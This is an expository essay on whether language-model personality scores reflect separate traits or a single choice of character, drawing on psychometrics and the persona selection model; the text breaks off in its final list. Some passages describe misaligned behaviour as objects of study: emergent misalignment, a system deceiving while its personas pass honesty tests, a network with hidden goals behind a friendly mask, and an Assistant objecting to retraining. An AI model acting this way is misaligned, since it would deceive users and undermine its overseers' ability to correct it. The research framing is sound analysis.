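# Do trait scores in language models measure separate traits or one choice of character?

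## Trait scores, and the comparisons that give them meaning

A trait score is a number that summarises how strongly a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, shows a trait such as honesty, warmth or diligence. Researchers get these scores from personality questionnaires, behavioural tests, and judges who rate the model's text. They usually treat each score as measuring a separate tendency, one that can change while the model's other tendencies stay the same. Whether this is true matters in practice, because a developer who trains a model to be warmer would like to know whether its honesty will change too.

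Suppose a chat model scores high on agreeableness, honesty and diligence. Someone then adds one line to its instructions, telling it to play a swindler, and all three scores change when the model retakes the tests. The added line may have changed three separate traits, or it may have changed only the character the model was portraying. A character, also called a "persona" in the literature, is a whole pattern of traits, beliefs and manner.

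*Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) gave thirteen psychological scales to chat models of the time. GPT-4 averaged 4.8 out of 5 on agreeableness and 4.7 on conscientiousness (diligence), while a human comparison group averaged 3.6 and 3.5. The researchers then told the older GPT-3.5 to play various roles. When it played a psychopath, its empathy score fell from 6.2 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale, its optimism score fell from 18 to about 12, and its score for avoiding close attachment doubled, but its score for confidence in its own abilities barely changed. When it played a liar, its empathy score fell only to 5.8 and its optimism score rose slightly. The liar result is consistent with a single choice of character, since a liar may have ordinary empathy, but also with empathy being a separate trait that the word "liar" doesn't affect.

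A chat model may also play a swindler badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray characters less faithfully as the characters get less moral, and that they struggle most with traits such as "Deceitful" and "Manipulative". The honesty score a model gets while playing a swindler can therefore reflect a poor portrayal.

### The vocabulary of model training

A *base model* is a network trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. It will continue a sermon or a ransom note in the matching voice. *Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into a chat model, and the *Assistant* is the character that a chat model portrays by default. *Fine-tuning*, which makes up much of post-training, is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

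A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the conversation, and the swindler instruction would go there. Small changes to it can matter. *Who is ChatGPT?* reports that removing the words "helpful assistant" from the system prompt lowered GPT-3.5's agreeableness score from 4.37 to 4.17. *Internal activity* is the numbers a network computes between receiving text and producing the next word. *Steering* means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to that activity while the model writes, which can change its behaviour without new instructions or retraining.

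Questionnaire scores seem to be usable only after post-training. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two different questionnaires covering the same five traits. The two questionnaires' scores for the same trait were unrelated in the largest base version of Meta's Llama 2 but agreed closely in the chat version of the same size.

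### From answers to a score

The procedure in that study is typical. The prompt contains a short biography, a statement such as "I value cooperation over competition", and a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers record the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. They present each statement alone so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. They then combine the answers into one score per trait.

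Some questionnaire statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) prints the honesty items of HEXACO, a questionnaire that covers six broad traits. Agreeing with "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large" raises the score. Another item says the respondent would be tempted to use counterfeit money if sure of getting away with it, and the scorer subtracts that answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. Reversed items protect against a respondent who agrees with everything. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses five regular and five reversed statements for every facet of agreeableness, so a model that answered 5 throughout would score 3, the middle of the scale.

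Behavioural tests give the model a situation instead of a statement. *Measure what Matters* (2025) uses situational judgement tests, in which the model decides what to do in a realistic scenario. With judged text, a person or a second model rates what the tested model wrote.

The score is the number, the disposition is the tendency in the model that the number reflects, if there is one, and the *construct* is the attribute that the test's designers set out to measure. The three can easily differ. The full name of the HEXACO trait is Honesty-Humility, and one of its items is about wanting to drive a very expensive car, so a chat model that denies wanting one gets a higher honesty score. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that a model can give agreeable answers without any tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research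 on language models, cites a finding that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

Lin treats validity as an argument for one interpretation of a score, and researchers have to make that argument again when the respondent is a program instead of a human. The review also adopts a strict causal requirement that the attribute must exist in the system and that changes in the attribute must produce changes in the score. The swindler may not meet the second condition, because his honesty score changed but a change in honesty itself may not have caused it.

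### Correlation, factors and discriminant validity

Two scores *correlate* when they tend to rise and fall together. Here are made-up scores, on a seven-point scale, for one model playing four characters:

| Character | Honesty | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6 | 5 |
| Nurse | 5 | 6 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 |
| Swindler | 2 | 3 |

Both columns average 4. The *covariance* is the average product of the two deviations from those averages:

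$$\text{cov}(H,A)=\frac{(2)(1)+(1)(2)+(-1)(-2)+(-2)(-1)}{4}=2$$

Covariance depends on the units of the scale, so we divide it by the spread of each column. The variance (the average squared deviation) is 2.5 in both columns, so the correlation is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect negative one.

A *principal component* is a weighted sum of scores, with weights chosen to account for as much of the total variance as possible. In the table it is honesty plus agreeableness, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. A principal component only summarizes the scores, whereas a *factor* is a hidden quantity that is supposed to explain why they move together. Once the factor is held fixed, the scores should no longer be related. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gives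 an example from a factor analysis of trait adjectives in a simulated population. One factor, labelled dishonesty, has a loading (the strength of an adjective's tie to the factor) of 0.94 for "sly" and −0.90 for "undevious", while disagreeableness and unconscientiousness appear as separate factors.

Factor analysis can't count dispositions on its own. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) shows that a model with one hidden variable and a model with two correlated ones can predict exactly the same covariances, so if one fits the data, the other does too.

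*Discriminant validity* is evidence that two tests do not measure the same thing. The standard check, which goes back to the psychologists Campbell and Fiske in 1959, is to measure several traits by several methods and see whether the same trait under different methods correlates more strongly than different traits do. Serapio-García and colleagues require an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. Low correlations between different traits are not enough. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic profiling methods, found low correlations between different traits, and concluded that neither method systematically confuses them. But the same trait measured by both methods correlated at only 0.06 on average, so two sets of random scores would have produced much the same table.

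### Four comparison sets

The correlation of 0.8 above depends as much on those four characters as on honesty and agreeableness. If we replace the judge with a rude but honest inspector (honesty 6, agreeableness 2) and the swindler with a charming one (honesty 2, agreeableness 6), the correlation falls to −0.32. Every correlation is computed across a set of cases, called its *comparison set*. Work on language models uses four kinds of comparison set.

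One can compare trait scores across models. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) did this and found clear differences between models in extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, but none in neuroticism that could be distinguished from chance. If a trait hardly varies between models, comparing them shows little about how it relates to other traits. Models also differ in many ways at once. A company that trains for honesty probably trains for politeness too, which would make the two scores rise together across models even if the traits were unrelated within each one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that comparing scores across models is meaningless until someone shows that the test works the same way in each.

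The second set holds the model fixed and varies the character in the prompt. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* uses 275 characters written to range from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Serapio-García and colleagues built 1,250 profiles by combining 50 short biographies (one describes an aquarium blogger with a peanut allergy) with five phrasings of the question and five answer formats. There is no reason to expect the same correlations from both collections, since the first deliberately varies temperament while the second varies hobbies and wording. In the second, a response bias, such as a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, could therefore account for more of the variation the scores share.

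For the third set, a researcher fine-tunes many copies of one model, each on different examples or on the same examples in a different random order, and then scores all the copies. Apart from measurement noise, differences between their scores come from training. This comparison is close to the one the developer with the warmer model wants, but it costs far more than writing prompts.

The fourth set is repeated answers under one prompt, which differ only because the model's choice of words is partly random. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) ran each of four models 100 times and found much more variation than in people who retake a test. The amount of variation available to correlate depends on the question. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the same personas repeatedly, and differences between runs made up 5.3%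 of the variance for feeling personally responsible for the climate but 35.5% for interest in politics.

*Stable Personas* (2026) compares three of these sources. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores, repeated conversations for 6.8%, and the choice of model for 0.3%. These shares depend on the design, since the study deliberately assigned personas of different intensity, and a narrower range would have reduced the persona's share. Still, a correlation computed across all such answers would mostly reflect differences between the assigned personas.

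The made-up scores show how this happens. Suppose the judge scores one character four times, and the pairs of scores for honesty and agreeableness are (6.1, 5.1), (6.1, 4.9), (5.9, 5.1) and (5.9, 4.9). The correlation between the two traits is zero. If the other three characters' scores have the same small scatter, the correlation across all sixteen answers is again 0.80. Both figures are correct, because the traits are strongly related across characters but unrelated within each one.

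### Differences between people, changes within a person

Psychologists met this problem long before language models. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses typing as an example. Across people, faster typists make fewer errors, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate. But any one typist makes more errors when forced to go faster, so the correlation between speed and errors changes sign within a person.

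Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden concluded in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people explains how people differ, which does not mean the factor does anything inside a single person. On their analysis, a study of many people supports the claim that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have scored lower, but not that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. Height, by contrast, does have an effect within one person, since platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. The three also cite simulations in which a model with one or two factors fitted the differences between people very well, even though each simulated person had a different hidden structure, some with one factor and some with more. By the same reasoning, a single clean factor across fifty language models would leave open how traits are related within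 any one of them.

Weinberger objected to this argument in 2015, saying that a hidden variable, if it causes anything, must do so within the person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind hidden-variable models.

With a language model, it is not obvious what should count as the person. It could be the network, in which case only comparisons across models are comparisons between people, or it could be the character, in which case 275 prompted characters are 275 people, though one network wrote all their answers. Character selection, the view that prompts and training act mainly by changing which characters a model is likely to portray, favours counting the character as the person. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) in effect does this too. It measured whether simulated people keep their order relative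 to one another on a given value when the conversation changes topic, and separately whether each one's own values keep their order of importance.

Variation within one individual is much easier to study in models than in people. Borsboom and colleagues call the assumption that would link it to differences between individuals untestable, because testing it would mean asking one person the same question over and over, with brainwashing in between. A model without stored memory starts every new conversation with no trace of earlier ones, so the repeated-answers set is an experiment that psychologists could only imagine. Researchers can also use fine-tuning or steering to change one trait in one model and check whether the others follow.

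## The argument that a trait score reports a choice of character

A base model has to predict text by millions of different writers. The character-selection view starts from the claim that a model can do this well only if it infers what kind of person is writing and then continues as that person would.

### From predicting text to portraying characters

Andreas (2022) made this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* with the example of a text that starts to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so ordinary knowledge about vegetables won't help a model much in predicting the next words. A good prediction depends on what else a person with that belief is likely to think.

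To show that a network can learn such things, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author but didn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. Setting the network's starting activity to the average for the first type made it write that type's statements 89% of the time.

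So a network can find bundles of beliefs if the text contains them. But Andreas put the bundles there, so the experiment doesn't show how tightly traits go together in text written by real people. Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes infer approximate and partial versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions.

In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described such a network as a *simulator*, which can portray characters with any goals, including opposite ones, without having those goals itself. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) built on this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argued that a chat model is closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied one part, because at any point many characters still fit the conversation, and each new exchange rules some of them out.

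Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on an object, so if the player makes it redo the final answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They think about characters in the same way, and conclude that a chat model has no true voice underneath and is "role-play all the way down". They were writing mainly about base models and took no position on whether a network represents characters internally.

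### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied the idea to models that have been through post-training. The three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they claim no originality, crediting Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others. They make four claims:

- Pre-training, the next-word training that produces a base model, gives the network a probability distribution over characters. This includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
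- Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example as evidence. Characters who would have answered as the example does become more probable, and the others become less probable.
- The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation narrows it further, and chance also affects which version of the Assistant appears.
- The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the finished system behaves.

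The updating step is Bayes' rule. If $P(c)$ is the probability that the Assistant is character $c$, then a training example in which the Assistant gives answer $y$ to input $x$ changes it to

$$P(c \mid x,y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x,c)$$

The four made-up characters in the earlier table show how this affects traits. Suppose all four are equally probable at first, and a training example shows the Assistant admitting a mistake.

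| Character | Honesty | Agreeableness | Probability before | Chance of admitting the mistake | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Nurse | 5 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Swindler | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The Assistant's expected honesty rises from 4 to 5. Its expected agreeableness also rises, from 4 to 4.8, although nobody was training for agreeableness. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to express a wish to harm people.

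They don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a system does. Post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The Assistant can also differ between contexts. A prompt packed with examples of it obeying harmful requests may be overwhelming evidence that it obeys all requests. The network can also fall out of character. When a user asks it to repeat the word "company" over and over, the output can degenerate into something like raw training text. Even when the network stays in character, it may portray the character badly.

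### From characters to trait scores

To get from here to a conclusion about trait scores, one needs an argument like this:

1. By learning to predict text, a model learns whole characters, including which traits tend to go together.
2. Prompts and training change a model's behaviour mainly by changing how probable each character is.
3. Honesty, warmth and other traits belong to the character that the model portrays.
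4. Therefore, when a trait score differs between two prompts or two versions of a model, the difference mainly reflects which character was in play.

Marks and colleagues hold some version of the first three statements but do not infer the last. They aim to predict how an assistant will behave, and they routinely use individual traits to do so. For example, they reason that an Assistant with a preference against harmful requests will also object to retraining that would make it comply. They also describe post-training as "refining" the Assistant, which could mean changing only one trait.

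The inference has a gap even if all three premises are true. *R$^2$A* (2026) divides a model's behaviour into two stages, the selection of a character and its realization:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x,p) = \int q(z \mid x,p)\,P(\tau \mid x,z)\,dz$$

Here $x$ is the task, $p$ is the prompt's description of a character, $z$ is the character the model adopts, and $\tau$ is what the model then does. A change in a trait score reflects a different choice of character only if $q$ changed. The score can also change because $P$ changed, which means the model plays the same character differently, for example by playing a swindler badly.

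### Three versions of the conclusion

The claim that trait scores report a choice of character can mean quite different things. In the weak version, evidence that a character has one trait changes the model's predictions about the character's other traits, as in the table above. This requires only that models learn which traits go together, and it is compatible with separate dispositions. Someone who catches a colleague cheating on expenses may also expect him to be rude, but his cheating and his rudeness can still be separate traits. The analogy is limited because a model uses its predictions about a character to write what the character says, while the observer's expectation doesn't make the colleague rude.

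*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a simple test for such expectations. The researchers describe a person who likes or dislikes risk, then ask the model which of two phone cases, identical except for colour, that person would use. If the answer changes with the description, the model has assumed a colour preference that the description didn't specify. A model that ignored the description altogether would also give stable answers about phone cases, so the researchers also ask which of two sales regions with equal expected sales the person would take on.

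The middle version is that differences in trait scores are *mostly* differences of character. This depends on the premise that prompts and training work mainly by reweighting characters. The premise is about proportions, so it could be true of prompts but not of training, or of small amounts of training but not large ones. On this version, a developer could still change honesty alone, but that would rarely happen by accident.

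On the strong version, traits have no causal role apart from the character. The network would contain nothing that amounts to honesty and that a researcher could increase without changing the rest of the character. None of the premises supports this. One premise is that traits belong to characters, but a trait that belongs to someone can still have effects of its own, as a person's shyness does. The strong version also requires characters to explain all of the behaviour in question, which Marks and colleagues explicitly don't claim.

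One of Andreas's own examples counts against this argument. Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were favourable, and fixing it at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. A good opinion of a product is an attribute of the imagined writer, though not a personality trait, and researchers could produce its effect by changing one number.

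The weak version therefore follows fairly directly from the argument. The middle version depends on facts about training that the argument can't establish, and the strong version goes further than the argument supports.

### One choice can settle many traits

A model could make a single choice of character and still have trait scores that vary in several dimensions, not just along one line, such as from good characters to bad ones. Similarly, choosing a town on a map settles its latitude, longitude and altitude together, even though these are three different quantities.

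A model might pick, with equal probability, a kind truth-teller, a harsh truth-teller, a charming fraud or a nasty fraud. That single choice would settle both honesty and warmth. But the two traits have zero correlation across the four characters, and it takes both trait scores to tell the characters apart. Four characters can differ in up to three independent ways, and 275 in up to 274. How many of these ways matter depends on which characters the model has learned.

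*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares characters in detail. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-27B fifteen paragraph-long character descriptions and also ran it as the plain Assistant. For each of these sixteen characters, they estimated how strongly the model preferred each of 500 tasks, which produced a list of 500 numbers per character. They then grouped similar lists and took one character from each group to cover the range of preferences. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly maps 275 roles, but uses internal activity instead of preferences.

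The character-selection view is compatible with honesty and warmth being different dimensions. It differs from the separate-traits view on what moves a model along them.

### Do prompts pick out characters?

Prompts are the easiest case for the premise about reweighting, and there is decent evidence that they change the character a model expresses. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) pooled 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas, and trained a classifier to predict the persona from the text. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time among 43 personas, against 2.3% by chance. When the researchers trained and tested it on text from a single model, accuracy was 50.8% for Gemma and 42.7% for Magistral. However, a classifier can identify personas by topic. An agent with a gardener persona will presumably write about gardens, whether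 or not its honesty or warmth has changed.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that, across several models, as descriptions became richer, the personas moved closer together in the models' internal activity and their behaviour became harder to tell apart. The effect differed between attributes. This finding is harder to fit with clean selection. If a description works by ruling out characters that don't match it, adding detail should generally leave each prompt with a narrower and more distinctive set.

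A defender of character selection could answer that the model still selects the right character but fails to realize it fully, because it can't keep track of so many details and its portrayal becomes more generic. That may well be right, but then a trait score from a character described in detail partly measures how well the model handles long descriptions.

### Does training create or edit traits?

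Training is a harder case because it changes the network itself. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not quite support the strict view that fine-tuning is just the Bayesian updating described above. They cite results on both sides. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, which suggests that later training mostly brings out what is already there. But small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to acquire the skill from scratch.

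One reply is that these are abilities, not traits. A person can learn chess without becoming kinder or more devious, and the network can likewise learn that the Assistant plays chess. This is reasonable, but the same training procedure adjusts the same network in both cases, and the persona selection model doesn't explain why training could create a new skill but not a new disposition.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports what it calls direct empirical support for the persona selection model. The researchers could detect emotion in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in post-trained versions, and concluded that post-training refines access to existing representations. The result shows that post-training needn't create the concept of an emotion. But a procedure that adjusted traits one at a time would also use existing concepts, so the finding doesn't favour selecting characters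 over adjusting traits. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a more demanding test. If post-training picks out a character that the base model already knew, the base model should contain all the ingredients of that character, and researchers can ask how much of the finished model's behaviour they can work out by questioning the base model.

Training might change just one trait, even if it adds no new behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post by Marks and colleagues, says that post-training refines and fleshes out the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas". If training can make the Assistant more knowledgeable but no funnier, it might also make it more honest but no warmer.

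The Bayesian picture allows training to change one trait alone. Suppose the text contains many honest people who are warm and just as many who are cold. Training examples that show more honesty, with no change in warmth, will then favour characters who are more honest but as warm as before. From the outside, this looks exactly like editing one trait. The two accounts differ in their predictions when the text contains few characters with the required combination of traits. If honest characters in the text are nearly always warm, a model that selects characters will have difficulty becoming honest and cold, while a model with separate dispositions should have no special difficulty.

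### Behaviour from outside the character

The premise that traits belong to characters fails for any behaviour that stays the same whichever character the model portrays. Marks and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned never to output sexual content, which they compare to a simulation whose output passes through a filter. A test for prudishness would give this model a high score even when it played a libertine, because the test would be measuring the filter.

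Some of their observations suggest that real models have something of this kind. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no user and no Assistant in it, the model always changed the subject. They also wrote a user message offering a coin flip, with a task Claude likes for heads and one it dislikes for tails. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the text in both cases, although the Assistant was not speaking.

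Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, so that all of the motivation still comes from the Assistant. They also mention that the network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences. In either case, part of a trait score may be common to every character a model plays, and comparing characters would then miss that part.

A subtler problem arises if something in the network selects which character to use. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know about the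 2024 Olympics, so both would do well on honesty tests even though the system as a whole is deceptive.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much characters leave unexplained:

- On the *operating system* view, the network just runs a simulation, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters inside it.
- On the *router* view, the network has also learned simple rules for switching between characters. It might bring in a livelier one whenever the user seems bored, and so pursue the user's attention even if no character wants it.
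- On the *shoggoth* view, which takes its name from a meme of an alien monster in a friendly mask, the network has goals of its own and portrays the Assistant only because this serves them.

They add that another character could be playing the Assistant and might distort it, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. The network could also be generating a story in which a helpful assistant is slowly corrupted, without the Assistant planning this.

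If the operating system view is right, a good measure of the Assistant's honesty is also a good measure of the system's honesty. If the shoggoth view is right, the same score describes only the Assistant character and could be useless for predicting what the system does when it stops playing that character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. In its favour, they argue that a network that can already portray helpful people can easily pass post-training by doing so, and that training tends to reuse what a network has already learned. But they also expect developers to keep increasing the amount of post-training, which gives networks more chance to learn goals that belong to no character. They had not noticed their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe this as an intuitive impression. Anthropic is confident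 that character selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete description or will remain a good one.

### Mistakes that no character would make

Some behaviour doesn't look like any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologized for the confusion. Other models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry", while doing well at much harder problems.

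Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to poor portrayal. A novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a brilliant chemist who thinks so too, and the mistake reflects the novelist's knowledge rather than the chemist's personality. In the arithmetic case, they suggest, the network predicts that the Assistant will answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. It also predicts that the Assistant will be right, and it fails to reconcile the two predictions.

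This explanation is plausible for spelling and arithmetic. But if a defender can blame poor portrayal for any behaviour that doesn't fit a character, no behaviour can count against the theory. Accepting the explanation also means accepting that a trait score can change without a change of character. A response bias towards "no" would shift any score that researchers calculate from yes-or-no answers, and it could do so for both the judge and the swindler.

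### Blends of characters

A model may also portray a blend of characters. One kind of blend is a mixture, in which the model plays different characters on different occasions. If it plays the judge in half its answers and the swindler in the other half, its average honesty score is 4, which is neither character's score. Mixtures fit the account of Marks and colleagues, who already describe the Assistant as a distribution, but they are a problem for anyone who reports only the average.

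In a compound, the model plays one character that combines traits from several. The rude but honest inspector from the earlier example has the judge's honesty and the bully's manners. Fiction has many such inspectors, so portraying one may be an ordinary choice of character. A rarer combination would require the model to combine traits that seldom or never appeared in one person in its training data. If models could portray every combination equally well, choosing a character would be the same as setting each trait separately, and the character-selection view would add no explanation. The view is therefore useful only if some combinations are much easier for a model to portray than others.

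## What a choice of character predicts about correlations between traits

If trait scores reflect a choice of character, the correlation between two traits should depend on which characters a language model portrays and how often it portrays each. Training for one trait should change the others by amounts that follow from the same characters. A small statistical model is enough to work out these relationships. It leaves out much of what Marks and colleagues describe, including poor portrayals, but its predictions can be proved wrong.

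### One hidden choice

In a *latent profile model*, every case belongs to one of several hidden classes, and each class has its own average on every trait. Psychologists have long discussed such models alongside factor analysis, for example in *Three multivariate models* (Gibson, 1959). Here a case is one conversation in which a language model gets a score on each trait, and the hidden class is the character the model portrays there.

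Suppose the language model portrays character $c$ with probability $p(c)$, and this character's average on trait $i$ is $m_i(c)$. The score in one conversation is then

$$x_i = m_i(c) + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is noise that averages zero. The key assumption is that, for a given character, noise in one trait is unrelated to noise in any other. If the swindler happens to be more honest than usual in some conversation, he is no more likely to be warmer than usual in it.

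To find the covariance of two traits, let $\mu_i$ be the overall average of trait $i$, which is the sum of $p(c)\,m_i(c)$ over all characters. A score's distance from $\mu_i$ has two parts, the character's own distance $m_i(c)-\mu_i$ and the noise. The covariance is the average product of these distances for the two traits. Every product that contains noise averages zero, which leaves

$$\text{cov}(x_i,x_j)=\sum_c p(c)\,[m_i(c)-\mu_i]\,[m_j(c)-\mu_j]$$

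So all the covariance comes from differences between characters. If the model portrays only one character, that character's average is the overall average, so the covariance is zero.

The prediction depends on the assumption that noise in different traits is uncorrelated within a single character. But a professional might be both warmer and more forthcoming on good days, and the two traits would then correlate within one character. A defender could save the assumption by counting the cheerful professional and the tired professional as two characters, but characters can be divided this way until no correlation is left within any of them. The prediction can therefore fail only if researchers decide what counts as one character before they look at the scores.

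Others have described language models in similar terms. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, whose weights change with the prompt. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can change a hidden "character" variable, which then affects the model's behaviour across many tasks. It does not claim that this is the only hidden variable behind the misbehaviour it studies.

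### Two characters, then three

Suppose a model portrays a professional in 80% of conversations and a saboteur in the other 20%. On a scale from 0 to 1, their made-up averages are:

| Character | Weight | Honesty | Warmth | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Saboteur | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The overall averages are 0.78 for honesty and 0.68 for warmth. On both traits the professional is 0.12 above the average and the saboteur is 0.48 below it, so

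$$\text{cov}(H,W)=0.8(0.12)(0.12)+0.2(-0.48)(-0.48)=0.0576$$

If the noise variance is 0.01 for every trait, honesty and warmth each have a variance of 0.0676, and their correlation is 0.0576/0.0676, or about 0.85. The same calculation gives about 0.71 for honesty and caution.

In this example, honesty correlates more strongly with warmth than with caution only because of noise, not because honesty is more closely tied to warmth. The two characters differ by 0.6 in warmth but only 0.3 in caution, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the variation in caution. Without noise, both correlations would be exactly 1, because two points always lie on a straight line.

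If we add a flatterer with honesty 0.3 and warmth 0.9, and give the professional, saboteur and flatterer weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the correlation between honesty and warmth falls to about 0.43. Even without noise it would be only 0.48. The choice of character still completely determines both averages. A modest correlation between two traits is therefore no evidence against character selection, since it may arise because some of the characters are warm but dishonest.

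### Learning from a single harmful act

The same numbers show how training could spread from one trait to others. Suppose a training example shows the Assistant slipping a security hole into a user's program. The professional would do this with probability 0.02, perhaps by accident, and the saboteur with probability 0.5. In the two-character case, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{saboteur}\mid\text{act})=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.02}\approx0.86$$

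The model's expected warmth falls from 0.68 to 0.28, although the example contained nothing cold or rude. Expected honesty falls from 0.78 to 0.38, and expected caution from 0.64 to 0.44. When an intervention aimed at one trait changes another, the effect is called *spillover*.

Suppose the user had asked for the security hole, say for a class on finding bugs, and both characters would have complied with the same probability. Complying is then no evidence of which character the Assistant is, so the saboteur's probability stays at 0.2 and no trait changes.

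With three characters, whether warmth falls or rises when honesty falls depends on which character gains probability. Moving 0.3 of the probability from the professional to the saboteur lowers both honesty and warmth by 0.18. Moving it to the flatterer instead also lowers honesty by 0.18 but raises warmth by 0.03. Moving 0.03 to the saboteur and 0.18 to the flatterer lowers honesty by about 0.13 and leaves warmth unchanged. Someone who saw only this last result would probably call honesty a separate trait, even though only the probabilities of three fixed characters changed.

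Real models do seem to update in roughly this way, at least when the evidence is in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked small chat models whether various statements were things they would say. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. In some runs the researchers also steered the model's internal activity towards the persona. They described the probability $P$ that the model answers like the persona with

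$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

where $b$ is the starting point, $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of steering, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. In ordinary Bayesian updating with equally informative examples, $\alpha$ would be zero and each example would add the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues let later examples count for less, following earlier findings. They treat steering as a change in the persona's initial probability, since it adds the same amount whatever the examples say.

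The formula predicted held-out results for Llama 3.1 8B with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely one. Half of the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so the model couldn't match the persona just by saying yes more often.

This supports the updating step but can't show spillover, because each experiment compared one persona with everything else and didn't measure other traits. The same curve would fit if "psychopathy" were a trait that the examples strengthen instead of a character that they make more probable. The derivation for steering even assumes that directions for different concepts barely interfere with one another, which is close to the separate-traits view.

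*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. It starts with a list of AI personas, asks a language model how each would answer each question, and uses a real person's answers to update the probability that they resemble each persona. The method depends on the list being representative. Calculating spillover in a real model would similarly require a list of the characters the model has learned and their probabilities, which nobody has.

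### Five predictions

Even without such a list, the latent profile model makes five predictions:

1. Trait scores correlate in the way that traits go together among characters in text.
2. The correlations shrink when the character stays the same.
3. The correlations change when researchers sample different characters.
4. Spillover from training depends on which character the training examples make more probable.
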